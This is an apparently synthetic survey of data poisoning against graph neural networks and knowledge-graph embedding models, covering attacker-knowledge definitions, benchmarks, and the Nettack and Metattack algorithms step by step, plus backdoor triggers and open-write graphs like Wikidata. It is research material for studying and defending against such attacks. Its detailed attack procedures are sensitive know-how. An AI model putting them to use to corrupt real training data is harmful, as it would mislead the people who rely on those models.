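# Data poisoning of graph and knowledge-graph models under black-box access

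## Graph models, knowledge-graph models and data poisoning

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. The attacker changes some of that data before training, and the resulting model performs worse or gives specific wrong answers the attacker wanted.

Data poisoning can target graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) joined by links (edges), such as papers joined by citations or accounts joined by friendships. Two families of models learn from graphs. Graph neural networks (GNNs) mostly classify nodes, while knowledge-graph embedding models fill in missing facts. Researchers have poisoned both kinds of model on benchmark data, usually with full access to the model under attack, which an attacker with black-box access doesn't have.

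### Classifying nodes

Cora, a citation graph, is the best-known test case. Its nodes are 2,708 research papers and its edges are citations. Each paper belongs to one of seven classes and has a feature vector recording which of 1,433 words occur in it. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) helped establish the standard task, in which the model is given the labels of only 20 papers per class, 140 in all, and must predict the classes of the others.

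Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is still a usual target in attack papers. One layer of it computes, for each node $i$,

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $h_j^{(l)}$ is node $j$'s input vector to layer $l$ (in the first layer, its features), $N(i)$ is the set of $i$'s neighbours, and $d_i$ is the number of neighbours plus one for the node itself. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer roughly averages a node's vector with those of its neighbours, giving less weight to neighbours with many links. The average is exact if all the nodes involved have the same number of links. This is a form of message passing, and with two layers each node draws on nodes up to two steps away.

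Training adjusts the weights until the model classifies the 140 labelled papers correctly. But the vectors of those papers are mixtures of their neighbours' vectors, and most of the neighbours have no label. Training therefore uses the whole graph, so changing a citation between two unlabelled papers can alter what the model learns.

How much a graph model's accuracy depends on the edges varies by dataset. Kipf and Welling's GCN classified 81.5% of test papers correctly on Cora, against 55.1% for a comparable network that ignored the citations. On PubMed, a larger citation graph, the figures were 79.0% and 71.4%. An attacker who rewrites edges therefore has more potential to reduce accuracy on Cora.

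The averaging also suggests that nodes with few links are more exposed. Suppose a paper has two links and all its neighbours are about as well connected. Its new vector is the average of three vectors. Adding one false link makes it the average of four, so the false neighbour supplies a quarter of the result. For a paper with 99 links, the same edit supplies about one per cent. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-tested seven attacks in some 453,000 training runs, and their results broadly fit this arithmetic. On well-connected nodes in three citation graphs, with no defence in place, average misclassification rates were only 5% to 28%.

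### Predicting missing facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Bulgaria, capital, Sofia). Such graphs are missing many facts. In *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017) cite a finding that more than 66% of person entries in Freebase and DBpedia, two large public knowledge graphs, have no birthplace. Link prediction is the task of predicting the missing facts. Given (Bulgaria, capital, ?), the model ranks every entity in the graph as a candidate answer.

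Knowledge-graph embedding (KGE) models do this by learning a vector for each entity and each relation, and a scoring function turns the three vectors of a triple into one number, higher for more plausible triples. Two scoring functions are enough to follow most of the attacks. TransE, from Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, treats a relation as a step from head to tail:

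$$f(h,r,t) = -\lVert \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{t} \rVert$$

With $\mathbf{h}=(1,0)$ and $\mathbf{r}=(0,2)$, a tail at $(1,2)$ gets the best possible score, 0, and a tail at $(4,2)$ gets −3. DistMult, from Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, multiplies instead of adding:

$$f(h,r,t) = \sum_k h_k\, r_k\, t_k$$

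DistMult gives the same score when head and tail are swapped, so it cannot represent the direction of a relation such as ownership. TransE has trouble when one head has several correct tails, because it pulls them all towards the same point. Later models fix some of these problems. ComplEx uses complex numbers so that the order of head and tail matters, and ConvE, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced, passes the head and relation vectors through a small convolutional network.

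To train TransE, Bordes and colleagues take each true triple, replace its head or tail with a random entity, and adjust the vectors until the true triple scores better than the corrupted one by some margin. Each entity has a single vector, used in every triple where the entity occurs. This sharing lets the model generalise, but it also helps a poisoner, because a false triple about Sofia moves Sofia's vector and so changes the scores of the true triples about Sofia.

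The usual measure of a link predictor is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Evaluators hide one entity in each test triple, have the model rank all candidates for it, and average one divided by the rank of the correct entity. If three correct answers come out at ranks 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. Evaluators normally remove other candidates that are also true before ranking, a step that Bordes and colleagues proposed, so that a model isn't penalized for ranking another correct answer first. MRR is most sensitive to changes at the top of the list. An attack that pushes a correct answer from first place to second lowers that triple's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while one that pushes it from rank 10 to rank 100 lowers it by only 0.09.

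### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

In poisoning, the victim (the model that the attacker wants to damage) is trained after the attacker has changed the data. In evasion, the model has already been trained and is not retrained, and the attacker changes only the input on which it makes a prediction. This difference in timing is especially important for graphs, because both attacks can consist of the same edit to the same edge. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a review by Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), covers both with a single formula, and the only difference is whether the model learned from the original graph or the altered one.

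Ngo and colleagues scored each edit against a model trained on the clean graph (evasion), then retrained the model on the edited graph and scored the edit again (poisoning). With one change per target on Cora, the Nettack attack made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of its targets under evasion and 33.5% under poisoning. The gap can be much wider. On Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages, the FGA attack succeeded on 1.9% of targets under evasion and 20.5% under poisoning against RUNG, a GNN built to withstand such edits. Part of such a gap may come from the retraining itself, since a second training run can classify borderline nodes differently, and ten of every fifty targets were the nodes that the model had classified correctly by the smallest margin. Even so, an attack's success rate under evasion is not a reliable estimate of its success rate under poisoning.

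A backdoor is a form of poisoning that stays hidden until the attacker uses it. The attacker plants a trigger in the training data, such as a small group of nodes connected in a fixed pattern, so that the model learns to associate it with a chosen class. The trained model classifies ordinary nodes normally and misclassifies only nodes that carry the trigger. The attacker must therefore alter the data before training and attach the trigger to a target node at prediction time.

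Attacks also differ in aim. A targeted attack is meant to change specific predictions, such as the class of one account or the rank of one fact. An untargeted attack is meant to lower overall performance, which for a link predictor means a lower MRR across the test set. Jin and colleagues divide targeted attacks on nodes into direct attacks, which edit the target's own links or features, and influencer attacks, which edit only other nodes and rely on message passing to affect the target.

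The attacker works within a budget, the largest number or share of changes allowed. For a graph with node features, Ngo and colleagues write it as

$$\sum_{u<v} |A_{uv}-A'_{uv}| + \sum_{u,k} |X_{uk}-X'_{uk}| \le \Delta$$

where $A_{uv}$ is 1 if nodes $u$ and $v$ share a link and 0 if not, $X_{uk}$ is feature $k$ of node $u$, and the primed versions belong to the altered graph. With yes-or-no features this simply counts edits. Their targeted attacks get a $\Delta$ of one to five per target. Untargeted attacks usually get a percentage of all edges, and five per cent of Cora's is about 250. For knowledge graphs the budget counts added or deleted triples.

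A budget doesn't account for how hard each edit is to make. Linking two accounts the attacker owns is trivial and deleting a link between two strangers may be impossible, but each counts as one edit.

### Who can change the data

The best-documented case of open write access is Wikidata, the public knowledge graph behind Wikipedia, which also supplies search engines and digital assistants. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) report in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, a paper on detecting vandalism in Wikidata, that the graph receives about ten edits a second. Some bad edits get through, as in 2017, when somebody altered the entry for Bulgaria and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got the answer "Despacito", a pop song.

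The same paper's dataset covers two years of human edits, and its published rates imply that other editors undid roughly 370,000 of them, not counting edit wars and changes that people reversed themselves. Some of the undone edits were surely honest mistakes. The rates do not apply to Wikidata as a whole, because the researchers kept the undone edits but only a sample of the rest.

Undoing an edit also takes time, and Trokhymovych and colleagues found that vandalism lasts more than twice as long in other languages as it does in English. A model trained on a copy of the graph made in the meantime would learn from the bad edit, and the later correction would not affect the model until it was retrained.

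This record shows that strangers can write to a graph like Wikidata and that false statements can spread from it into products, but it is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a model this way. A vandal wants people to see the edit, whereas a poisoner would choose edits for their effect on a model and prefer that nobody noticed them.

Attackers may be able to poison some knowledge graphs just by publishing the right text, without editing the graph itself. Bhardwaj (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, points out that software often extracts knowledge graphs from web pages or from what users write, which makes it easy to inject false data.

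The case for social and financial networks rests more on plausibility. Jin and colleagues describe scenarios, not recorded attacks on a GNN, in which fraudsters fake connections to customers with good credit and spammers create fake followers to spread false news. Account holders control their own links, and anyone who can open many accounts controls many nodes. Citation networks are more restrictive, because authors can use their own papers' reference lists to add links to almost any paper but cannot remove other people's citations. Adding links may be enough, since Kipf and Welling treat citations as undirected, so a new paper that cites an old one also contributes to the old one's vector.

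Benchmarks can easily obscure these differences because they typically let the attacker flip any edge. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), a study of language models that answer from knowledge graphs, stresses that judging the severity of a poisoned graph requires an attacker model that specifies who can write to the graph.

### The benchmarks

A handful of datasets recur in nearly all of this work. Sizes for the node-classification graphs are those of Ngo and colleagues.

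- Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,069 citation links and seven classes.
- Citeseer, also a citation graph, has 3,327 papers, 3,668 links and six classes.
- PubMed has 19,717 papers, 44,325 links and three classes.
- ogbn-arxiv is much larger, with 169,343 computer science papers, 1,166,243 citations and 40 classes.
- Squirrel has 5,201 Wikipedia pages, 217,073 links and five classes.
- Chameleon, built the same way around another topic, has 2,277 pages, 36,101 links and five classes.

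Edge counts vary between versions of the same dataset. Kipf and Welling list 4,732 edges for Citeseer, so a 5% budget allows 237 changes in their version and 183 in the newer one.

Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are homophilic, meaning that linked nodes tend to share a class, while Squirrel and Chameleon are heterophilic, meaning that linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. Squirrel and Chameleon are also far denser. Squirrel has about 42 links per page, while Cora has fewer than two per paper.

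Three datasets serve for link prediction.

- FB15k-237, taken from Freebase, has 14,541 entities, 237 relations and 272,115 training triples, according to *Orthogonal Relation Transforms with Graph Context Modeling for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019).
- WN18RR, taken from the English lexical database WordNet, has 40,943 entities, 11 relations and 93,003 triples, of which 86,835 are for training.
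- UMLS, a small medical graph, has only 135 entities and a few dozen relations.

The first two are corrected versions of older datasets in which many test triples were reversed training triples. For example, the training set might state that one word is a broader term for another, while the test set stated that the second is a narrower term for the first. Dettmers and colleagues showed that a simple rule exploiting this could match the best models of the time, and they made WN18RR to remove the shortcut from the WordNet data.

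All of these are much smaller than the graphs an attacker might care about. At ten edits a second, Wikidata receives more edits in eight hours than FB15k-237 has training triples.

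## What an attacker knows: white-box, gray-box and black-box access

A white-box attacker knows everything about the victim, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, and a gray-box attacker is anywhere in between. Authors generally agree on these definitions but disagree on what counts as "little", so the same attacker can be gray-box in one paper and black-box in another.

Researchers outside graph learning have also used "black-box" for attackers with different knowledge. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) cites one earlier paper whose black-box attacker knew all the features the victim used, and another whose attacker had only the raw data. Real access is often mixed, as in the paper's example of a commercial malware detector with a publicly known architecture, private training data, and both public and secret features. The paper proposes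 describing attackers by what they know of the features, the learning algorithm and the training examples, and by which features they can change.

### What access consists of

For graph models, six questions cover most of what matters.

- Does the attacker know the architecture, for instance that the victim is a two-layer GCN or that a link predictor uses DistMult's scoring function?
- Does the attacker know the parameters, meaning the learned weights or vectors?
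- How much of the training graph can the attacker see, including the node features?
- Does the attacker have the labels that the victim learns from?
- Can the attacker query the victim, and does it return scores or only final decisions?
- Does the attacker know when the victim's owner will retrain it?

Knowing a model's parameters means something different in poisoning, because the attacker edits the graph before the model has learned its weights from it. White-box poisoning therefore means knowing enough to repeat the training on any edited graph and work out the resulting weights. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), includes the training algorithm, its settings and its starting weights in what an attacker may know about the model.

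Whether an attacker has the labels can distinguish gray-box from black-box access in node classification, but not in link prediction on knowledge graphs. In Cora, the classes of the 140 labelled papers are separate from the citations, so an attacker could have one without the other. A link predictor learns from the triples themselves, so anyone with the training graph has all the training data.

According to Cinà and colleagues, some attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance which test examples to target, and earlier work did not state this assumption. On the usual node-classification benchmarks, an attacker who has the graph also has this knowledge, because the graph includes the test nodes without their labels.

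### How the definitions differ

Jin and colleagues let a black-box attacker see the graph and node features and query the victim for "output scores or labels", but not see the parameters or training labels. Their gray-box attacker may have the training labels and use them to train a surrogate (a model to attack in place of the victim). Ngo and colleagues also say that a black-box attacker lacks "model parameters and labels", but their definition doesn't mention outputs. The review by Jin and colleagues is also internally inconsistent. They later bar black-box attackers from seeing predicted probabilities, and they list NIPA, a poisoning attack that adds fake nodes, as gray-box in the overview table but include it among the black-box attacks in the text.

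Two 2026 papers on poisoning GNNs define gray-box access differently. In *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026), the attacker's knowledge of the victim model is "typically its architecture and training data". The gray-box attacker in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) also has the full graph, but does not know "the victim model's architecture or parameters".

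Authors disagree on whether black-box poisoning is possible. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) describes a black-box attacker as one who can only query the victim model on "some of the samples" and so generally cannot poison it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) treats poisoning as black-box by definition, because it happens before the victim model has any parameters. Under that definition, even an attacker who knows the architecture, the whole graph and every label has only black-box access.

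Definitions of black-box access differ most on the training data. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), says a black-box attacker may be able to query the model but has "no other information about how the model is trained". *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also rules out access to the training data, while *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) allows queries and access to part of the data. But *When Confidence Turns Against You*, a study by Memariani, Sharma and colleagues of poisoning knowledge-graph embeddings, uses "black-box" for an attacker who "only has access to the training graph". NIST's definition would make that attacker gray-box.

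In the table, a dash means that the definition leaves the point open.

| Source | Term | Architecture | Parameters | Training graph | Training labels | Victim's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | black-box | – | no | yes | no | yes |
| Ngo and colleagues | black-box | – | no | – | no | – |
| *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* | black-box | – | no | yes | – | – |
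| *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* | black-box | no | no | no | no | for some samples |
| *Graph Neural Backdoor* | black-box | no | no | part | – | yes |
| *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* | black-box | no | no | no | no | – |
| NIST | black-box | no | no | no | no | sometimes |
| Memariani and colleagues | black-box | no | no | yes | does not apply | no |
| Ngo and colleagues | gray-box | – | no | yes | yes | – |
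| Peng and Xu | gray-box | typically | no | yes | yes | – |
| Ma, Wang and Yan | gray-box | no | no | yes | yes | – |

Other terms are not much clearer. *MaSS* (2023), a poisoning attack on knowledge-graph embeddings, replaces the usual terms with "clear-box" and "opaque-box". "No-box" has at least two meanings. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) uses it to mean that the attacker has access to neither the model's parameters nor its predictions, while *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) uses it for any attack designed on a surrogate.

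### Three hard cases

In benchmarks, an attacker who has all the data but doesn't know the victim's architecture can easily happen to pick a surrogate of the same type. Ngo and colleagues fix one surrogate for each attack, whatever the victim is, because a real attacker may not know the architecture. They also tune surrogates and victims over the same range of settings and use the same split of the nodes for different models. If the surrogate and the victim are both GCNs, they differ mainly in their random starting weights, so the attack should do about as well as one by an attacker who knew the architecture.

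The terms white-box, gray-box and black-box describe what the attacker knows, but success also depends on whether the attacker guesses the rest correctly. A GCN is the obvious guess because it is a common victim and, according to Peng and Xu, the typical surrogate. A success rate against a GCN alone is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack works when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. Papers need to report results separately for victims that share the surrogate's architecture and victims that don't.

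An attacker who can read the plausibility score of any triple is harder to classify. Memariani and colleagues study this attacker, who fits neither of their two categories, because their white-box attacker has the parameters and gradients and their black-box attacker has only the graph. This access is black-box under Jin and colleagues' definition but gray-box under NIST's, since the attacker also has the training graph.

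Access to a model's scores can be very strong access if nothing limits the number of queries. A DistMult model of FB15k-237 with 200 numbers per vector has about 3 million parameters, while the dataset's entities and relations can form about 50 billion triples, each with a score. An attacker who knew the scoring function could in principle use enough of those scores to work out vectors that reproduce the model's behaviour, but a few hundred queries would be far too few. The number of queries therefore matters more here than whether the access is called white-box, gray-box or black-box.

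Memariani and colleagues trained a surrogate on the graph and used its scores to simulate the victim's, without querying a deployed victim. Their results are therefore closer to a measure of what an attacker could do with the full training graph and a model of the attacker's own, which is almost the paper's definition of black-box access.

The last case is an attacker who sees only part of the graph. *Graph Neural Backdoor* treats access to some of the training samples as black-box, while *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* treats it as gray-box. *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which is about copying a model rather than damaging it, has a more useful scheme. It grades the attacker's knowledge of node features and of links separately, as complete, partial or none. It also accounts for whether the attacker has a "shadow graph", such as another part of the same large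 network, on which to train a model.

Seeing only part of the graph can mislead an attacker as well as limit them. Suciu and colleagues point out that an attacker with incomplete training data may exploit gaps that the victim's data do not have, and so overestimate the attack's effect. The error can be large in a graph, as the earlier arithmetic for a GCN layer shows. An attacker who sees only two of a paper's 99 links would expect one false neighbour to supply a quarter of the paper's new vector, but it would supply only about one per cent.

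Ma, Wang and Yan acknowledge that partial knowledge of the graph "typically reduces attack effectiveness". They assume full knowledge because they want to test robustness against strong attacks. This is sensible for judging a defence, but an outsider with an incomplete view of the graph would probably have lower success rates than they report.

### Why queries are worth less in poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker can test each edit by querying the model with the altered input, then revise the input and try again. In a poisoning attack, querying the current victim model only shows how it behaves after training on the existing data. The attacker can't observe an edit's effect on the victim until the owner retrains the model on a graph that includes the edit.

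An attacker who poisons a recommender system, which learns from records of which users chose which items, may wait a long time to see the effect. In *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) designed LOKI, a poisoning attack that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that needs a great deal of feedback. They estimated that retraining an online recommender once takes between a few hours and days. At three hours each, 1,000 trials would take 125 days, and at one day each, almost three years. Their attacker also can't make the owner retrain the system and doesn't know when retraining happens. LOKI therefore gets its feedback from a local simulator made of several recommendation models, and it estimates the effect of each injected record mathematically because retraining even the simulator would be too slow.

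Some threat models obscure how much retraining an attack needs. *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs* (Banerjee, Chu and colleagues, 2021) also uses reinforcement learning, and assumes that the attacker can get scores from "query oracles". The first oracle gives the current model's score for a false triple, which the attack uses to judge how suspicious the triple would look. An ordinary query could supply this score. The second gives the target's score from a model trained on the graph with a set of false triples added, which the attack uses to judge how well that set works. This oracle must therefore train a new model for every trial, which an ordinary prediction service doesn't do.

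Even an attacker willing to wait would have trouble telling what effect their edits had. A graph like Wikidata receives hundreds of thousands of edits a day, so a change in one score after a daily retraining could have many causes besides the attacker's few edits. Retraining from different random starting weights can also change the score. Each trial is also a real edit that other people can notice and undo.

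General surveys of machine-learning security reflect this difference. NIST lists query access as a capability for evasion attacks, privacy attacks and attacks that waste a system's computing power, but not for poisoning. Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box poisoning used surrogates instead of queries. *FRAME* (2025), a risk-assessment framework, separates black-box poisoning with feedback during training from black-box poisoning with feedback while the model is in service. This distinction is useful because feedback during training usually requires some inside access.

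A poisoner can still use queries to help choose a surrogate that behaves like the victim, to help pick which triples to alter, and to check after a retraining whether the attack worked. Knowing the retraining date would also help where editors undo bad edits, because the poison needs to survive only until the owner copies the data for retraining.

### What "black-box" graph attacks still assume

Much of the black-box literature on graphs is about evasion rather than poisoning. Of the five black-box attacks in the 2020 overview by Jin and colleagues, three are evasion attacks. The other two are poisoning attacks that mainly target node-embedding methods and community-detection algorithms rather than GNNs, although the attack on node embeddings also transferred to a GCN.

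The most common remaining assumption is that the attacker knows the whole training graph. It persists even when access to the model is very limited. In the evasion attack by Ma, Deng and Mei, the attacker sees neither parameters nor predictions and may alter the features of only a few nodes, none of them with many links. But to choose those nodes, the attacker calculates where random walks across the graph would lead, with as many steps as the victim model has layers. This requires knowing every link in the graph and at least guessing the number of layers. LOKI's attacker, whom Zhang and colleagues call black-box, can see every user's full activity history.

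Outside graph research, black-box attackers do not always have access to the training set. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), which concerns models that predict numbers, the black-box attacker has no such access and must collect a substitute dataset.

Whether an attacker can realistically have full knowledge depends on the graph. Ma, Wang and Yan defend the assumption for citation networks, where anyone can look up papers, their topics and their references. It is also reasonable for open knowledge graphs, but much less plausible for a bank's transactions or a social network's private links, even though fraud and spam are common motivating examples in this research. Even when the source is public, the training graph may differ from it, because the victim model's owner may use only part of the data, add private data or remove suspicious edits before training.

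Many attacks on GNNs also assume that the attacker has the same node features as the victim. On Cora these are usually the word indicators that come with the dataset. A victim who instead computed features from the papers' text with a language model would train on different inputs from the attacker's, even if the attacker had every paper and citation.

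## Poisoning a graph neural network with full access

An attacker who can repeat the victim's training exactly still has trouble choosing the best edits, because even a small graph allows too many combinations to try. The main attacks on GNNs differ in how they narrow the search and whether they account for retraining when choosing edits.

### A two-level problem

Researchers usually write the poisoner's task as one optimization problem inside another:

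$$\max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{atk}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{train}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big)$$

Here $G$ is the original graph, $\Phi(G)$ is the set of graphs the attacker can reach within the budget, and $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The owner chooses the weights that minimize $\mathcal{L}_{train}$, the model's error on the labelled nodes. The attacker chooses the graph that maximizes $\mathcal{L}_{atk}$, such as the error on the unlabelled nodes, knowing that the owner will train on that graph. In an evasion attack the weights stay fixed, so the inner minimization over $\theta$ disappears.

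A graph of seven nodes is enough to show the difference. Each node has one feature, and the model averages it with the features of the node's neighbours. Training only sets a threshold midway between the averages of the two labelled nodes, and the model classifies nodes with averages above it as plus.

- Node a, labelled plus, and its one neighbour have feature 1, so a's average is 1.
- Node b, labelled minus, and its one neighbour have feature −1, so b's average is −1.
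- Test node u and its one neighbour have feature 0.2, so u's average is 0.2.
- Node c has feature 1, no label and no links.

The threshold is 0, so the model classifies u as plus. The attacker then links b to c. The average for b becomes (−1 − 1 + 1)/3 = −1/3, and after retraining the threshold is midway between 1 and −1/3, at 1/3. The average for u is still 0.2, which is now below the threshold, so u flips to minus although nothing near it has changed. With the old threshold u would have stayed plus, so the same edit succeeds as poisoning but fails as evasion. The retrained model still classifies a and b correctly, so the owner would see nothing wrong in its accuracy on the labelled nodes.

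Seven nodes form only 21 pairs, so a computer could try every edit. Cora-ML, a version of Cora often used in attack research, has 2,810 papers as nodes and 7,981 links between them. The nodes form about 3.9 million pairs, and the attacker can flip any pair by adding a missing link or deleting an existing one. A 5% budget allows 399 flips, and the number of ways to choose them has more than 1,700 digits. Each candidate graph needs its own training run. At one second per run, testing every single flip once would take 46 days, and repeating this to choose 399 flips one at a time would take about 50 years.

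For images, attackers avoid this kind of search by using the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each input changes. They adjust every pixel slightly in the most harmful direction. An edge in a graph is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change it slightly. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) note in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that finding the best edits is often NP-complete even when the weights are fixed, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

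Attackers who change edges rely on approximations, but exact answers exist for the related problem of flipping training labels while leaving the edges alone. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses the fact that training a sufficiently wide network is equivalent to fitting a simpler classifier. For that classifier, choosing the poison and training on it reduce, without approximation, to a single problem that standard solvers can handle. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses a similar reduction for poisoned node features.

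### Nettack

The first well-known approximation is Nettack, a targeted attack that can change both edges and features. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) introduced it in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, where they state the full two-level problem and then replace it with a much easier one.

They begin by simplifying the model. Removing the non-linear function from a two-layer GCN leaves

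$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2 X W)$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the matrix that performs the GCN's weighted averaging, $X$ holds the node features, and a single weight matrix $W$ replaces those of the two layers. The softmax function turns scores into class probabilities. The attacker trains this model once, on the clean graph, and then keeps $W$ fixed. For a target $v$ that originally belongs to class $c_0$, the attacker tries to maximize

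$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq c_0} [\hat{A}^2 X W]_{v,c} - [\hat{A}^2 X W]_{v,c_0}$$

This is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the original class. When it is positive, the simplified model misclassifies the target.

The search is greedy. At each step, the algorithm computes the loss that would result from each permitted change to an edge or a feature, makes the best change, and repeats this on the altered graph until the budget runs out. This is fast because changing one edge affects few entries of $\hat{A}^2$, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each of them in constant time. The formula also gives the exact change in the simplified model's loss. When they compared gradients with the true effects of flipping edges, the gradients were often inaccurate, sometimes even about whether an edit would help or hurt.

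Because $W$ is fixed, the algorithm ignores how edits affect training. In the seven-node graph, such a search would score the link between b and c at zero, since it has no effect on u while the threshold stays at 0. It would rank a link from u to b higher, because that link lowers u's average to −0.2. That edit also works after retraining, when the threshold would be 0.2. Nettack in effect designs an evasion attack and relies on its edits still working after the owner retrains the model.

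Zügner and colleagues also wanted the changes to be hard to notice, so they set two limits in addition to the budget. First, they fit a power law to the number of links per node before and after the attack and test whether both sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. A typical test of this kind wrongly flags 5% of pairs that do come from the same distribution. Theirs would flag 95%, so an edited graph passes only if the two sets are almost indistinguishable. Second, the attacker may add a word to a paper only if it already appears elsewhere in the dataset together with enough of the paper's existing words. The words that the attack most often added to papers on neural networks included "david" without this limit, and "probabilistic" and "bayesian" with it.

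Changes within these limits can still be large for the target itself. In the main tests, the budget was the target's number of links plus two, so a paper with three links could receive five changes. Its authors might well notice that, even if the statistics of the whole graph barely changed.

After Nettack edited the Cora-ML graph within this budget, a GCN retrained on it classified only 1% of the targets correctly, compared with 90% on the clean graph. The share fell from 88% to 2% on a version of Citeseer and from 93% to 6% on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs. Influencer attacks through five of the target's neighbours were much weaker, leaving 67% of the Cora-ML targets correctly classified.

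The size of the edit budget explains much of Nettack's success on Cora-ML. A simpler attack that chose its edits by gradient left only 3% of targets correctly classified there, almost as few as Nettack, while linking the target to random nodes of other classes left 61%. PolBlogs separates the methods better, since the gradient attack left 41% of targets correctly classified and the random one 36%. Nettack also succeeded on 95% of targets with 100 links or more, which may seem to contradict the earlier arithmetic about well-connected nodes, but it could make over 100 edits to each. It was far less successful in later tests by Ngo and colleagues that allowed a single edit per target.

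### Metattack and the meta-gradient

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, present an attack, generally known as Metattack, that aims to lower a model's accuracy across the whole graph and takes retraining into account. It treats the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training, and calculates the meta-gradient, which is the gradient of the attacker's loss after training with respect to the graph. This calculation differentiates through the model's training.

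The seven-node example has a meta-gradient that one can work out by hand. Suppose that the link between b and c can have any weight $w$ from 0 to 1. The average for b is then $(-2+w)/(2+w)$, and the retrained threshold is $w/(2+w)$. The margin by which u stays above the threshold is

$$0.2 - \frac{w}{2+w}$$

At $w=0$, the meta-gradient of this margin is −1/2, while the ordinary gradient, which holds the threshold fixed, is zero. The meta-gradient can be used to find the harmful link, but it overstates the link's effect. A constant slope of 1/2 would put the threshold at 1/2 for a complete link, but the true value is 1/3.

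For a GNN trained for $T$ steps on a graph with adjacency matrix $A$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_A^{meta} = \nabla_f \mathcal{L}_{atk} \cdot \big[\nabla_A f_{\theta_T}(A) + \nabla_{\theta_T} f_{\theta_T}(A) \cdot \nabla_A \theta_T\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect that an edge has on the predictions while the weights stay the same, as in evasion. The other term is its effect through the weights. To find $\nabla_A \theta_T$, the attacker follows the training one step at a time. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a small multiple $\alpha$ of the training gradient from the weights, so the dependence of the weights on the graph builds up as

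$$\nabla_A \theta_{t+1} = \nabla_A \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_A \nabla_{\theta_t} \mathcal{L}_{train}(f_{\theta_t}(A))$$

Researchers call this unrolling the training.

The attacker doesn't know the true classes of the unlabelled nodes, so cannot calculate the error on them directly. In the most successful version of the attack, Zügner and Günnemann use predicted classes instead.

1. Train a simplified GCN, almost identical to Nettack's, on the clean graph and record its predictions for the unlabelled nodes.
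2. Start again from random weights and train the model on the current graph, for 100 steps in the main experiments.
3. Measure how far the trained model's output differs from the recorded predictions, and calculate the meta-gradient of this loss for every pair of nodes.
4. Reverse the sign for pairs that already have a link, because the only possible change there is a deletion.
5. Flip the pair with the highest score, skipping any flip that would isolate a node or break Nettack's limit on the numbers of links.
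6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

One training run thus gives an estimate for all 3.9 million node pairs in Cora-ML, whereas an exact search would need a run for each pair. The predictions from step 1 stay fixed as the graph changes. Peng and Xu later made the attack somewhat stronger by updating the predictions during the attack.

The attack needs a lot of memory because the attacker must store a value for every pair of nodes as well as the weights from every training step. Zügner and Günnemann put the practical limit at roughly 20,000 nodes, about the size of PubMed, on an ordinary graphics processor. For PubMed, they reported results only for an approximation that needs less memory, which raised a GCN's error from 13.8% to 16.4%.

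By changing 5% of the edges, the full attack raised a GCN's error from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs. Even the smallest of these increases, on Citeseer, left the GCN doing worse than a simple classifier that ignored the links. The damage depended strongly on the share of edges changed. On Cora-ML, changing 1% of the edges raised the error only to 17.0%, while changing 10% raised it to 34.5%.

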